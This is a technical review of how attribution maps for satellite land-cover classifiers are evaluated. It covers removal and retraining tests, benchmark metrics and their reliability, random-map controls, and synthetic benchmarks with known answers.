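An analyst who uses both randomisation and robustness tests can reject the edge detector and the noise, but the mirrored map passes both kinds of test whenever the original does. If the network relies on a pasture in the west of the tile, the mirrored map consistently highlights whatever lies in the east, and it changes when the weights change. Its histogram is identical to the original's, so Efficient MPRT gives both maps the same score. To detect the error, the analyst has to alter the highlighted land in the east and see that the network's pasture score hardly changes.

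## Testing whether the highlighted pixels drive the prediction

A removal test can show that the mirrored map is wrong, because replacing the pixels it highlights lowers the class score no more than replacing an equal area elsewhere. The test doesn't require a reference map or a judgment about what the network should use. It works well when a class depends on one small object, but much less well when the class is a field or a forest.

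### From one removal to a score curve

The result of a single removal depends on how much of the image the analyst replaces, so researchers usually replace more and more of it and plot the score at each step. They can start with the pixels that have the highest attributions ("most relevant first"), in which case a good map makes the score fall early, or with the lowest ("least relevant first"), in which case a good map keeps the score high for as long as possible.

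*IROF* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020) proposed a widely used version of this test, iterative removal of features. The method divides the image into segments of similar pixels and ranks the segments by their average attribution. It then replaces them, from highest to lowest, with the mean colour of the dataset. After each replacement, it divides the network's new score by the original one, and it reports the area over the curve of these ratios. For example, if the ratios are 1, 0.6 and 0.2, their average is 0.6 and the area over the curve is roughly 0.4. A worse map might give 1, 0.9 and 0.8, for an area of roughly 0.1.

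Some tests remove segments instead of single pixels because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing one barely changes the prediction. The choice can change which attribution method scores best. According to *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), a method that finds the few pixels that most disrupt the prediction may score very well under pixel removal and poorly under segment removal. Segments suit land cover better because an analyst usually wants to know whether a field mattered.

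The baseline value matters at least as much. On 40 photographs, Rieger and Hansen tested whether removing segments chosen using the plain gradient map lowered the score more than removing random segments. With the mean colour as the baseline, the difference was very clear (a t-statistic of 5.44). With black as the baseline, the t-statistic was 1.58, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

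A map can also beat a random order in a removal test without containing any information about the model. On photographs of skin diseases, random removal got an IROF score of 19.2, the plain gradient 25.7 and Integrated Gradients 29.2. An edge detector, which doesn't use the model, got 30.3. Grad-CAM (35.2) and SmoothGrad (35.3) did better. An edge detector can do well on this test because the informative parts of an image often lie along edges.

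### Why a field survives removal

Klotz and colleagues removed pixels from a DeepGlobe image of farmland, from most to least relevant according to its Grad-CAM map. The predicted probability of agricultural land was 0.98 after removing 10% of the pixels, 0.64 after 50% and 0.31 after 90%. The field's texture repeats across the image, so the remaining pixels were enough for the network to recognize farmland. On a photograph of a dog, such a slow decline would suggest a bad map.

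An invented example shows how much this distorts the scores. Suppose a tile has ten equal segments, nine of pasture and one of village. The network gives each class its full score while at least one segment of that class remains, and 0 once they are all removed. A perfect map for each class highlights all of that class's segments equally and nothing else. The table compares it with a random map, averaged over all possible orders. The score is the area over the curve when the most relevant segments are removed first and the area under it when the least relevant are removed first, so higher is better for both.

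| Class and removal order | Perfect map | Random map |
|---|---|---|
| Village, most relevant first | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Pasture, most relevant first | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Village, least relevant first | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Pasture, least relevant first | 0.91 | 0.90 |

When the most relevant segments are removed first, the perfect pasture map scores far below even the random village map. Averaging such scores over classes would mostly measure how much land each class covers. Klotz and colleagues recommend removing the least relevant segments first because this treats large and small classes more evenly, and in the example both perfect maps get 0.91. But the random pasture map gets 0.90, so the reversed order is no better at detecting a bad map of a field.

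The same redundancy affects correlation measures. The faithfulness estimate, one of the most common, removes sets of pixels and correlates each set's total attribution with the resulting drop in the prediction. If the prediction barely changes whichever set is removed, every drop is close to zero and the correlation depends on tiny fluctuations. Klotz and colleagues warn that the result can then be misleading or even undefined for a faithful map.

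The analyst could instead replace all the pasture in a tile at once. This shows whether the prediction depends on the pasture, but not whether it depends more on the corner that the map highlights than on the rest. If pasture fills the tile, there are no other pixels to compare it with.

### Retraining after removal

A falling score has two possible causes. The network may have lost information it relied on, or the patched image may be out-of-distribution. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two by retraining. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

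1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the mean of their channel.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with other shares, up to 90%, and train five networks for each share.

The new network is trained on patched images, so the patches are no longer unfamiliar input. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the original network had not been trained on altered images, not because information was missing.

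They also built artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which were informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy soon fell, as though the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left.

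By this standard, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings on three sets of photographs. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map. Only variants that averaged the squares of the noisy gradients, or took their variance, clearly beat random rankings.

These results don't show that the losing maps were unfaithful. ROAR, like the retraining experiment of Tahiliani and colleagues, tests a new network, which can learn to use whatever remains. Suppose the original classifier recognises pasture by its hedges and the map correctly highlights them. A new network trained on images without the hedges can learn the colour of the grass and reach the same accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, and in a tile full of grass that may mean removing almost the whole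 tile.

Removing pixels can also leave a clue, because the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. If a map traces a river exactly, replacing the river with a flat colour leaves a river-shaped hole, and a network can easily learn that such holes mean water. This clue is clearer when the map follows the river more closely.

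Smooth maps also seem to have an advantage. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than a more detailed method on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, but smoothing the detailed map closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in ROAD, a related test that avoids retraining. This is a reason for caution when Grad-CAM scores best in a removal test, because its map of a Sentinel-2 tile has only 16 cells and is very blurry.

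ROAR also takes too much computation for most analysts. It requires 25 training runs per attribution method, and Rieger and Hansen estimated that testing all their methods on ImageNet would take 241 days on eight graphics processors. Land-cover networks are often smaller, but they need the same number of runs.

### The 2025 benchmark

The most thorough comparison of attribution methods on satellite scenes is the one by Klotz and colleagues. They trained a CNN on each of three datasets in which a tile can have several labels:

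| Dataset | Images | Tile | Classes | Labels per tile | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet (the reBEN version) | Sentinel-2, 10 bands | 1,200 m across | 19 | 2.95 | ResNet-50 |
| DeepGlobe | Colour, 3 channels | 60 m across | 6 | 1.71 | ResNet-18 |
| Five Billion Pixels | Gaofen-2, 4 bands | 1,024 m across | 24 | 2.61 | ResNet-18 |

They applied occlusion, LIME, Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT to 1,024 test images from each dataset and scored the maps with ten metrics, two for each of five properties. As a control, they scored a map of random numbers in the same way. They measured faithfulness with the faithfulness estimate and IROF, and robustness with the local Lipschitz estimate and average sensitivity, which uses the average change in the map instead of the largest. For randomisation, they used Random Logit and Efficient MPRT, both from the previous section. Two other metrics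 compared the maps with reference maps.

The last two, sparseness and complexity, measure how concentrated a map is, using the Gini index and entropy respectively. Both give better scores to maps with a few bright pixels, which suits photographs better than land cover. For a DeepGlobe tile filled with forest, an occlusion map that highlighted the whole forest evenly got a sparseness of 0.08, while an LRP map that highlighted one small area got 0.47. Klotz and colleagues call the LRP map misleading. It might be, but a network can recognise a forest from one clearing, and they do not test whether this network did.

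The formula they print for IROF contradicts their description of it. It averages the remaining scores:

(1/(K + 1)) × Σ f(image after removing k segments) / f(original image), for k = 0 to K

This is roughly the area under the curve, so a better map gets a lower value, although the text says higher is better. For the two curves above, the formula gives 0.6 for the good map and 0.9 for the bad one. Rieger and Hansen's original definition uses the area over the curve. The published results fit that definition, because the random map has the lowest IROF score on all three datasets. The error is probably in the printed formula, not the calculations.

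### How reliable the metrics are

Before comparing the attribution methods, Klotz and colleagues rated the metrics themselves with MetaQuantus, a framework from Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. No one knows the true quality of a map, so MetaQuantus instead checks whether a metric behaves sensibly when something else changes. It adds noise either to the image or to the network's weights. Weak noise leaves the predicted label unchanged, and strong noise changes it. The metric gets four marks between 0 and 1:

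- Under weak noise, its scores should keep a similar distribution. The mark is the average p-value of a statistical test, which is high when the two sets of scores look alike.
- Under weak noise, it should rank the attribution methods in the same order.
- Under strong noise, the distribution of its scores should change. The mark is 1 minus the p-value.
- Under strong noise, its scores should get worse.

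The metric's reliability is the average of the four scores. In a test on ImageNet with noisy weights, removing pixels one after another scored 0.515, 0.719, 1.000 and 0.863, for an average of 0.774. The low first score doesn't indicate a flaw, because the p-value averages about 0.5 when two sets of scores differ only by chance. A sound metric will therefore often average no more than about 0.875.

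Klotz and colleagues ran this on 512 images per dataset. Averaged over the datasets and both kinds of noise, the reliabilities were:

| Property | Metric | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.79 |
| Robustness | Average sensitivity | 0.68 |
| Randomisation | Efficient MPRT | 0.68 |
| Randomisation | Random Logit | 0.60 |
| Concentration | Complexity | 0.63 |
| Concentration | Sparseness | 0.57 |
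| Faithfulness | IROF | 0.60 |
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness estimate | 0.56 |

The two localisation metrics came last. On photographs, Hedström and colleagues had found pixel removal more reliable than the local Lipschitz estimate (0.70 versus 0.62), the opposite order. That fits the idea that large, repetitive classes weaken removal tests, though the two studies used different removal metrics and attribution methods.

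How the removal is done makes a considerable difference. Klotz and colleagues repeated the rating of IROF on BigEarthNet with four settings:

| Baseline value | Removal order | Reliability of IROF |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Least relevant first | 0.75 |
| Mean | Most relevant first | 0.64 |
| Black | Most relevant first | 0.61 |
| Random uniform values | Most relevant first | 0.58 |

Reversing the order added 0.11, while switching from black to the mean added only 0.03. They did not try the reverse order with black or random values, so the gain may depend on combining it with the mean. They recommend the top row, but they compared attribution methods using the metrics' standard settings.

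On BigEarthNet, IROF got 1.0 for changing under strong noise but 0.01 for getting worse, which is hard to believe. Under the definitions of Hedström and colleagues, this means that its scores changed clearly and nearly always improved once the prediction had broken down. Klotz and colleagues interpret the marks the opposite way, as meaning that the distribution stayed the same and the scores consistently fell. IROF may actually fail in this way, perhaps because it divides by an original score that the noise has made very small. Or the software may have compared the scores in the wrong direction, in which case the correct mark would be near 0.99 and the average of the four marks would rise by about 0.25. Until someone checks this, 0.60 is weak evidence that IROF is unreliable.

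Even a correct reliability figure does not show that a metric is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a metric ignored the map and reported the network's probability for the class. Weak noise would hardly affect it, strong noise would lower it, and it would always rank the attribution methods as equals. Its marks would be about 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, giving a reliability of 0.875, higher than that of any metric in the benchmark. Hedström and colleagues state that validity cannot be determined without true answers, and Klotz and colleagues repeat the warning. So the local Lipschitz estimate's reliability of 0.79 is no reason to prefer robustness over faithfulness when testing what drove a prediction.

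### Grad-CAM against a random map

Klotz and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a general starting point because it is fast, easy to read and scores well on many metrics. The table below shows all their scores except those for localisation. Each cell lists the scores for BigEarthNet, DeepGlobe and Five Billion Pixels in that order, and higher is better throughout.

| Metric | Grad-CAM | DeepLIFT | LRP | Occlusion | LIME | Random map |
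|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.73, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.66, 0.67, 0.75 | 0.61, 0.69, 0.69 | 0.64, 0.75, 0.81 | 0.61, 0.53, 0.65 | 0.39, 0.44, 0.37 |
| IROF | 0.56, 0.65, 0.62 | 0.59, 0.65, 0.59 | 0.51, 0.66, 0.58 | 0.48, 0.68, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.66, 0.55 | 0.44, 0.57, 0.39 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.88, 0.68, 0.75 | 0.49, 0.41, 0.45 | 0.71, 0.61, 0.53 | 0.87, 0.69, 0.69 | 0.50, 0.66, 0.56 | 0.85, 0.84, 0.85 |
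| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.99, 0.96, 0.99 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.71, 0.43, 0.81 | 0.05, 0.56, 0.41 | 0.60, 0.78, 0.45 |
| Sparseness | 0.46, 0.43, 0.57 | 0.60, 0.71, 0.70 | 0.55, 0.54, 0.65 | 0.35, 0.31, 0.50 | 0.58, 0.52, 0.55 | 0.07, 0.19, 0.06 |
| Complexity | 0.47, 0.42, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.48, 0.43 | 0.20, 0.26, 0.28 | 0.52, 0.40, 0.48 | 0.46, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.00, 0.03, 0.00 |
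| Random Logit | 0.81, 0.83, 0.71 | 0.40, 0.46, 0.29 | 0.23, 0.22, 0.29 | 0.74, 0.82, 0.73 | 0.66, 0.72, 0.67 | 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 |
| Efficient MPRT | 0.67, 0.49, 0.46 | 0.49, 0.66, 0.69 | 0.25, 0.42, 0.26 | 0.42, 0.34, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.23, 0.16 | 0.26, 0.36, 0.17 |

Grad-CAM beats the random map in 19 of the 24 comparisons, including all six for faithfulness. Its IROF lead is 0.12 on BigEarthNet, 0.08 on DeepGlobe and 0.23 on Five Billion Pixels. As expected from the example of the pasture and the village, the lead is smallest on DeepGlobe, where tiles have the fewest labels and one class often fills the whole image.

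The random map's five wins are better evidence about the metrics than about Grad-CAM. It wins Random Logit on every dataset because random maps for two classes have nothing in common. It also beats all five methods for average sensitivity on DeepGlobe and Five Billion Pixels. Klotz and colleagues explain that uniform random values remain fairly stable on average. But if the software draws a new map each time, the value at any one pixel changes by a third of the full range on average. A metric on which such maps score as robust can't be used to judge whether a map is stable.

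Efficient MPRT has a similar problem. The random map scores at least as well as LIME on it for all three datasets, even though the random map doesn't depend on the network's weights. The local Lipschitz estimate is the most reliable metric, but it doesn't help in choosing among Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and LRP, which all score between 0.96 and 1.00.

Grad-CAM does well on faithfulness but is not the clear winner. Occlusion has the highest faithfulness estimate on two datasets, but the metric favors it because both replace pixels and measure the drop in the model's output. On DeepGlobe, Grad-CAM comes fourth of the five methods. Averaged over the datasets, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT tie for the best IROF score at 0.61, and the other three reach 0.58. The tables give no margins of error, so the 0.03 gap may be due to chance.

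Klotz and colleagues also averaged the most reliable metric from each of the five categories, and Grad-CAM came first. Its lead comes largely from the complexity metric, which measures how concentrated a map is and which they warn against using for classes that cover a lot of land. Averaging the published figures for IROF, the local Lipschitz estimate and Efficient MPRT gives DeepLIFT 0.74 and Grad-CAM 0.71. Adding complexity reverses the order, with 0.66 for DeepLIFT and 0.68 for Grad-CAM. The fifth metric, which measures localisation, hardly separates the two.

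The better argument for Grad-CAM is its average Random Logit score of 0.78, against 0.38 for DeepLIFT, which means its maps differ much more between classes. This result may not carry over to other designs, because all three networks were ResNets, in which each cell of the final grid contributes an exactly calculable part of the score. The comparison also left out HiResCAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Grad-CAM is a sensible first map for a ResNet land-cover classifier, but the benchmark doesn't show that it is the most faithful one.

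### Earlier and later comparisons

Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos (2021) numerically compared attribution methods for remote-sensing classifiers that assign several labels, but they measured only robustness and complexity, according to *Quantitative Analysis of Primary Attribution Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Remote Sensing* (Mohan and Peeples, 2023). Neither property shows whether the highlighted pixels affected the prediction.

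Mohan and Peeples added faithfulness, randomisation and other properties, and tested five methods on three datasets. By average rank, occlusion did best on the aerial photographs of UC Merced, GradientSHAP on the Sentinel-2 tiles of EuroSAT, and HiResCAM on MSTAR, a set of radar images of military targets. However, one method would rank first even if none of the five had found what the network relies on, and the numbers behind these ranks are small. On UC Merced, the correlation between attributions and changes in the prediction was 0.056 for occlusion, the best method, and 0.020 for GradientSHAP and HiResCAM, the worst. A random map should score about 0, but they did not test one. They used 210 images for UC Merced, 100 for EuroSAT and 40 for MSTAR, and trained only the output layer of each network.

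Two evaluations from 2026 concern buildings, which should suit removal tests better because they are small and distinct. The networks also label every pixel, so removing one roof prevents them from detecting it, even if many others remain. In *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI in Semantic Segmentation*, Hammoud, Gizzini and Ghandour tested Grad-CAM and five related methods by masking the highlighted pixels, and then by masking everything else.

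In Hammoud and colleagues' tests, the network found 93.6% of the building pixels before any masking. It still found 85.7% after they masked the pixels that Grad-CAM highlighted, but only 49.1% after they masked those highlighted by Score-CAM, which weights the channels by their effect on the score instead of by gradients. When they kept only the highlighted pixels, the network found 74.8% with Score-CAM and 54.8% with Grad-CAM, so Score-CAM did better on both tests. They conclude that Score-CAM is the most reliable of the six methods.

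But they highlighted every pixel above a fixed threshold, so the highlighted areas could differ in size between methods. If Score-CAM's maps are broader, masking them removes more of the image and keeping them preserves more of it, which improves the method's score on both tests. A map that highlighted the entire image would get the best score on both. The second test also produced very strange images. The share of other land that the network wrongly marked as building rose from 1.4% to 72.9% with Grad-CAM and 45.8% with Score-CAM, so the network's output on these images is poor evidence of what it does on normal ones.

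Yilmaz and Kavzoglu, in *Towards Global Interpretability*, applied 16 metrics to three methods on 547 aerial image patches from Massachusetts. Three of the metrics that are meant to capture faithfulness each chose a different winner:

| Metric | Plain gradient | GradientSHAP | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.002 | −0.020 | −0.016 |
| Faithfulness estimate | −0.08 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
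| IROF | 4.95 | 5.52 | 6.46 |

They favour Guided Grad-CAM because it scored best on most of the 16 metrics, many of which measure concentration or overlap with the buildings. To compare the metrics, they rescaled each one by the spread of its three values, which can make a trivial difference look large. The raw scores for maximum sensitivity ranged only from 0.5855 to 0.5857, but the rescaled scores ranged from −1.2 to 1.2. Like Hammoud and colleagues, they had no random map for judging which differences matter.

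An analyst can easily add such a control to a single tile. For example, the analyst can divide the tile into segments, rank them by their attribution in the map, replace the top fifth of the tile's area with the band means, and record how much the class score falls. The analyst then repeats this for twenty random selections of equal area and for the fifth with the strongest edges. If the village score falls by 2.0 with the map's selection, 0.3 on average with the random ones and 0.5 with the edges, the map has located something the network uses. If the pasture score falls by about 0.1 in every case, the test hasn't distinguished a good map from a bad one, and the analyst should record the result as inconclusive rather than count it against the map.

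## Comparing maps with known answers

When a removal test is inconclusive, as it often is for a large field, an analyst can compare the attribution map with a known answer. A reference map can show whether the highlighted pixels in a tile labelled "Pastures" are pasture, but not whether the network used them. Synthetic data come closer to showing what the network used, because researchers choose the formula that turns each image into a label, and a network that has learned the formula has to use the pixels that the formula depends on.

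### Scores when one class fills the tile

Klotz and colleagues compared their attribution maps with reference maps using two localisation metrics. Top-K intersection is the share of the K pixels with the highest attributions that lie inside the class. Relevance rank accuracy is the same measure with K set to the number of pixels in the class, so a perfect map always scores 1. With a fixed K of 1,000, even a perfect map would score only 0.225 for a village that covers 225 pixels.

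If pasture fills the tile, every pixel belongs to the class and every map scores 1, including a map of random numbers. If the class fills only part of the tile, a random map's average score is the class's share of the area. In a tile that is 90% pasture and 10% village, a score of 0.90 would be excellent for the village map but no better than chance for the pasture map.

A simple correction takes this into account:

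corrected score = (score − random map's score) / (1 − random map's score)

A map no better than random gets 0, and a perfect map gets 1. Applied to the published top-K scores, the correction gives:

| Dataset | Random map | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM, corrected | Other four methods, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| DeepGlobe | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.07 to 0.24 |
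| Five Billion Pixels | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.02 |

Grad-CAM ranks first on all three datasets, but on two of them its brightest pixels fall inside the class barely more often than random pixels do. Because the published scores are rounded, the true value for either of these two datasets could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.07.

Klotz and colleagues suggest that top-K scores are highest on DeepGlobe because its tiles have the fewest labels. This would help explain the random map's 0.59, but not Grad-CAM's lead over it. Tiles with a single class add the same amount to both scores, and the correction removes their effect. Suppose half the tiles have one class, so both maps score 1 on them, and on the other half Grad-CAM scores 0.6 and the random map 0.4. The averages are 0.8 and 0.7, which give a corrected score of 0.1/0.3 = 0.33. The mixed tiles alone give 0.2/0.6, also 0.33.

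Relevance rank accuracy gives Grad-CAM corrected scores of 0.02, 0.17 and 0.15 on the three datasets, in the same order. BigEarthNet is again close to chance, but Five Billion Pixels looks better than before. A random map's average score should be the same on both metrics, since it should equal the average share of the tile that a class covers, yet on DeepGlobe it was 0.59 on one and 0.37 on the other. The two averages may cover different tiles or labels, so each score is best compared with the random score on the same metric.

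The localisation metrics also came last in the reliability ratings, with 0.52 for relevance rank accuracy and 0.51 for top-K intersection. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to tiles with a single class, where these metrics always give 1. A metric that always gives 1 is stable under weak noise, as it should be, but it also doesn't change under strong noise, when it should. Its four marks are therefore roughly 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5.

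However, the ratings were similar on all three datasets, and BigEarthNet tiles have nearly three labels on average, so a second cause seems likely there. If Grad-CAM scores only 0.03 above a random map, its score can hardly fall when noise destroys the prediction. Klotz and colleagues recommend using localisation metrics that account for the size of the class, and only where the reference map is accurate. The correction above accounts for size in a simple way, but it doesn't detect a map that merely follows edges. In a tile of pasture and village, most edges are in the village, so an edge detector would beat a random map for "Urban fabric" without using the network.

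### Why the brightest pixels can lie outside the class

A score near chance may mean that the map is wrong, but there are at least three other explanations.

The cells of the Grad-CAM grid may be too large. A hamlet of 150 by 150 m fills a quarter of a 300 m cell, so if a map highlights exactly the right cell and treats all its pixels alike, only 25% of the highlighted pixels lie in the hamlet. Cell size is unlikely to be the main problem on BigEarthNet, because the CORINE inventory leaves out areas smaller than 25 hectares. Even a 25-hectare area covers nearly three 9-hectare cells, unless the edge of the tile cuts it off. DeepLIFT and LRP, which produce a value for every pixel, did slightly better than Grad-CAM on relevance rank accuracy, but they beat the random map by no more than 0.06 on either metric.

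Errors in the reference map can lower an attribution map's score, but they probably do not explain why Grad-CAM's top-K score is so close to chance. The same 25-hectare minimum means that a farmyard within a large pasture counts as pasture, and a small wood may not appear at all. Land cover can also change after the survey. Such errors reduce the score of a good attribution map but not that of a random one. If the reference map gave the wrong class for a fifth of the highlighted pixels, a perfect attribution map would score 0.8. It would take far more errors to bring that score down to chance, and ResNet-50 could hardly predict the BigEarthNet labels as well as it does if the polygons they come from had little to do with the land. Five Billion Pixels has hand-drawn reference maps, and Grad-CAM's top-K score is just as close to chance there.

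The third explanation is that the network uses the surroundings of a class to recognise it. Klotz and colleagues give the example of ships, which usually occur with sea. A network might recognise "Beaches, dunes, sands" partly by the water next to the sand, and a faithful map would then highlight the water and score badly. This would also fit the difference between the datasets. DeepGlobe has 6 broad classes, while BigEarthNet has 19 and Five Billion Pixels has 24, and finer distinctions probably depend more on context. But the datasets also differ in resolution, sensors and annotation, so this is a guess.

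An analyst can test the guess on a single tile by replacing the water with the band means, then separately doing the same to an equal area of inland fields. If replacing the water lowers the beach score more, the highlighted water is probably not an error in the map. If replacing the water doesn't change the beach score, the low localisation score probably does reflect a fault in the map.

### Building data with a known attribution

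To get data with a true attribution, researchers can write the function first and train a network to imitate it. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) introduced a framework for doing so with data that resemble climate fields. The function is a sum of separate terms, one for each input value:

F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + … + C_d(x_d)

The true attribution of input i is the change in its own term, C_i(x_i) − C_i(baseline value). For example, take F = x_1² − 2x_2 at the point (3, 1), with a baseline of zero. The output is 9 − 2 = 7, so the true attributions are 9 and −2. The methods give:

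| Method | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| True attribution | 9 | −2 |
| Plain gradient | 6 | −2 |
| Gradient times input | 18 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 | −2 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 9 | −2 |

The plain gradient measures sensitivity, the effect of a small change in the input, which is different from attribution. The benchmark's results support this distinction, though the plain gradient and SmoothGrad may still be good estimates of sensitivity. Gradient times input reproduced the known attributions accurately, which it can do when the function is nearly linear between the baseline and the input.

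*CSU Synthetic Attribution Benchmark Dataset* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2022) includes the true attribution for every output, so researchers can train any model on the data and compare any attribution method's results with the true attributions.

A benchmark built from a sum of separate terms leaves out the hardest case, where the score depends on a combination of inputs. Integrated Gradients and single-input occlusion are exact for any such sum that the network has learned perfectly. The score in the earlier harbour example can't be written as a sum of separate terms, and reasonable methods divide the credit for it differently. Land-cover classes often depend on such combinations, so a method that passes this benchmark may still give a questionable map of a harbour.

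*The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025) examines another difficulty, correlated inputs. If two bands nearly always rise and fall together, a network can imitate F while using the band that F doesn't use. A map that correctly showed this would disagree with the supposedly correct answer.

### Circles and squares

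Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, built a benchmark for CNNs. Each 65-by-65-pixel image contains circular and square outlines of random number, size and position. Pixels on an outline have the value 1 and all others 0. The network classifies each image by whether the circles or the squares cover more pixels.

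The task determines the correct attribution. Compared with a blank image, every pixel on a circle counts for the "circles" class and every pixel on a square counts against it. An image with 300 circle pixels and 200 square pixels therefore belongs to the "circles" class by a margin of 100 pixels. The correct map for "circles" is positive on circles, negative on squares and zero elsewhere, so the benchmark is a good test of whether a method gets the sign right.

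Mamalakis and colleagues trained the network on 450,000 images, and it classified just over 99% of another 50,000 correctly. They wanted this accuracy because a poorly trained network might not use the rule, which would make it impossible to tell an error in the map from an error in the network. They note that even this network only approximates the rule.

Two networks could also classify every image correctly and still have very different gradients. The training images contain only zeros and ones, so training never tests how a network responds to a value such as 0.5. Integrated Gradients from a blank image computes most of its gradients at these in-between values, and the plain gradient also depends on how the network behaves there. A gradient map that disagrees with the true attribution may therefore accurately describe the network's behaviour on images that never occur.

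The researchers then explained a second CNN, which counts atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air that carry water vapour across the oceans). It took simulated wind and moisture as input and answered zero, one, or two or more. It was trained on only 2,370 samples and reached 62% accuracy. No true attribution exists for this task, so they used it to see whether the problems found with the circles and squares also appeared on climate data.

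### Noise, lost signs and ignored zeros

Mamalakis and colleagues report three failures that geoscientists had tended to overlook.

Gradient shattering is the noise that makes gradient maps look speckled, and it tends to get worse in deeper networks. For example, if four neighbouring pixels on a circle should each get +1 but get +3, −1, +2 and 0, their average is correct, but the pixel with −1 seems to be evidence against a circle. An analyst who sees such speckle on a map of a field should add up the attributions over the field before interpreting single pixels.

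Some methods cannot show evidence against a class. The LRP rule that passes down only positive contributions can never produce a negative number from a positive class score. Its map may leave a square blank or show it as evidence for circles, but it cannot show it as evidence against them. Deep Taylor Decomposition has the same limitation because it is equivalent to this rule in ReLU networks. If a network classifies a tile as pasture with low confidence because the tile contains a village, such a map cannot show that the village counted against pasture.

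A combined version of LRP is designed to reduce both problems. It keeps the signs in the fully connected layers near the output and uses the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers. The upper layers can then assign negative relevance to a whole shape, and the lower layers pass it down without mixing signs from pixel to pixel. However, the lower layers can't show evidence both for and against the class within one shape.

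The third failure is that gradient times input always gives zero attribution to an input of zero. In the circles and squares, the true attribution of an empty pixel is also zero. But a CNN may recognise an outline partly by its empty centre, and a gradient-times-input map could not show that. In the climate task, the researchers had standardised each variable, so zero meant an average value. Average moisture at a location would therefore get no attribution, even if the network used it to rule out an atmospheric river.

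An analyst can create a test with a roughly known answer for an existing land-cover network by pasting a village from one tile into a forest tile. If the score for "Urban fabric" jumps, the pasted area must be responsible, because the rest of the tile hasn't changed. The attribution map should then highlight the village, and the village's share of the tile's area gives the chance level. Pasting in an equal-sized piece of forest from a third tile checks whether the seam alone has an effect. The test shows only whether the map highlights a large and obvious cause, but a map that fails it is of little use for subtle ones.

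### Comparing band attributions with physics

Experts often know more about which bands should matter than about which pixels should. Lee and Li (2026) turned this knowledge into a score for flood mapping with a framework called ADAGE, described in *Evaluating the Alignment Between GeoAI Explanations and Domain Knowledge*. Their networks use radar, visible and near-infrared bands to label each pixel as water or not.

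Radar passes through clouds that block visible light. Near infrared gets through thin cloud better than visible light does, and water absorbs most near infrared. Under cloud, a well-trained network should therefore rely mainly on radar, with some help from near infrared where the cloud is thin.

ADAGE measures what the network relied on without gradients. It puts the bands into groups and runs the network with every combination of groups, which takes eight runs for three groups. It replaces missing groups with their average values. A group's attribution at a pixel is the average change in the water score when that group is added, over all possible orders of adding the groups. Lee and Li then rank the groups and compare the ranking with the set experts would expect.

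If the expected set contains only radar, a pixel scores 1 when radar ranks first and 0 otherwise. If it contains radar and near infrared, a pixel scores 1 when these are the top two groups, 0.5 when visible light comes second and 0.25 when visible light comes first. As with localisation, a random ranking already gets a fair score. The third column below is calculated from the scoring rule:

| Pixels that the network correctly identified | Groups that experts expect | Random ranking | Networks |
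|---|---|---|---|
| Water under cloud | Radar (1 of 3) | 33% | 55% to 91% |
| Water under cloud, low near infrared | Radar, near infrared (2 of 3) | 58% | 96% to 99% |
| Flooded open land | Radar intensity (2 of 5) | 33% | 99% to 100% |
| Flooded urban land | Radar coherence, settlement map (3 of 5) | 48% | 80% to 93% |

Coherence in the last row measures how closely two radar passes match, and it drops when water surrounds buildings.

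Networks with similar accuracy could differ widely in alignment. In the first row, five types of network had nearly the same overlap with the true water area, between 84% and 86%. But alignment was 54.65% for SegFormer, which isn't a CNN, and 90.91% for SMAGNet, an earlier design by Lee and Li. Across ten training runs of a U-Net with a ResNet-50 encoder, the standard deviation was 0.75 percentage points for overlap and 13.35 for alignment. The calculation has no random element, so the trained networks themselves must respond differently when bands are missing. Tahiliani and colleagues similarly found that two equally accurate networks for crops ranked the bands differently.

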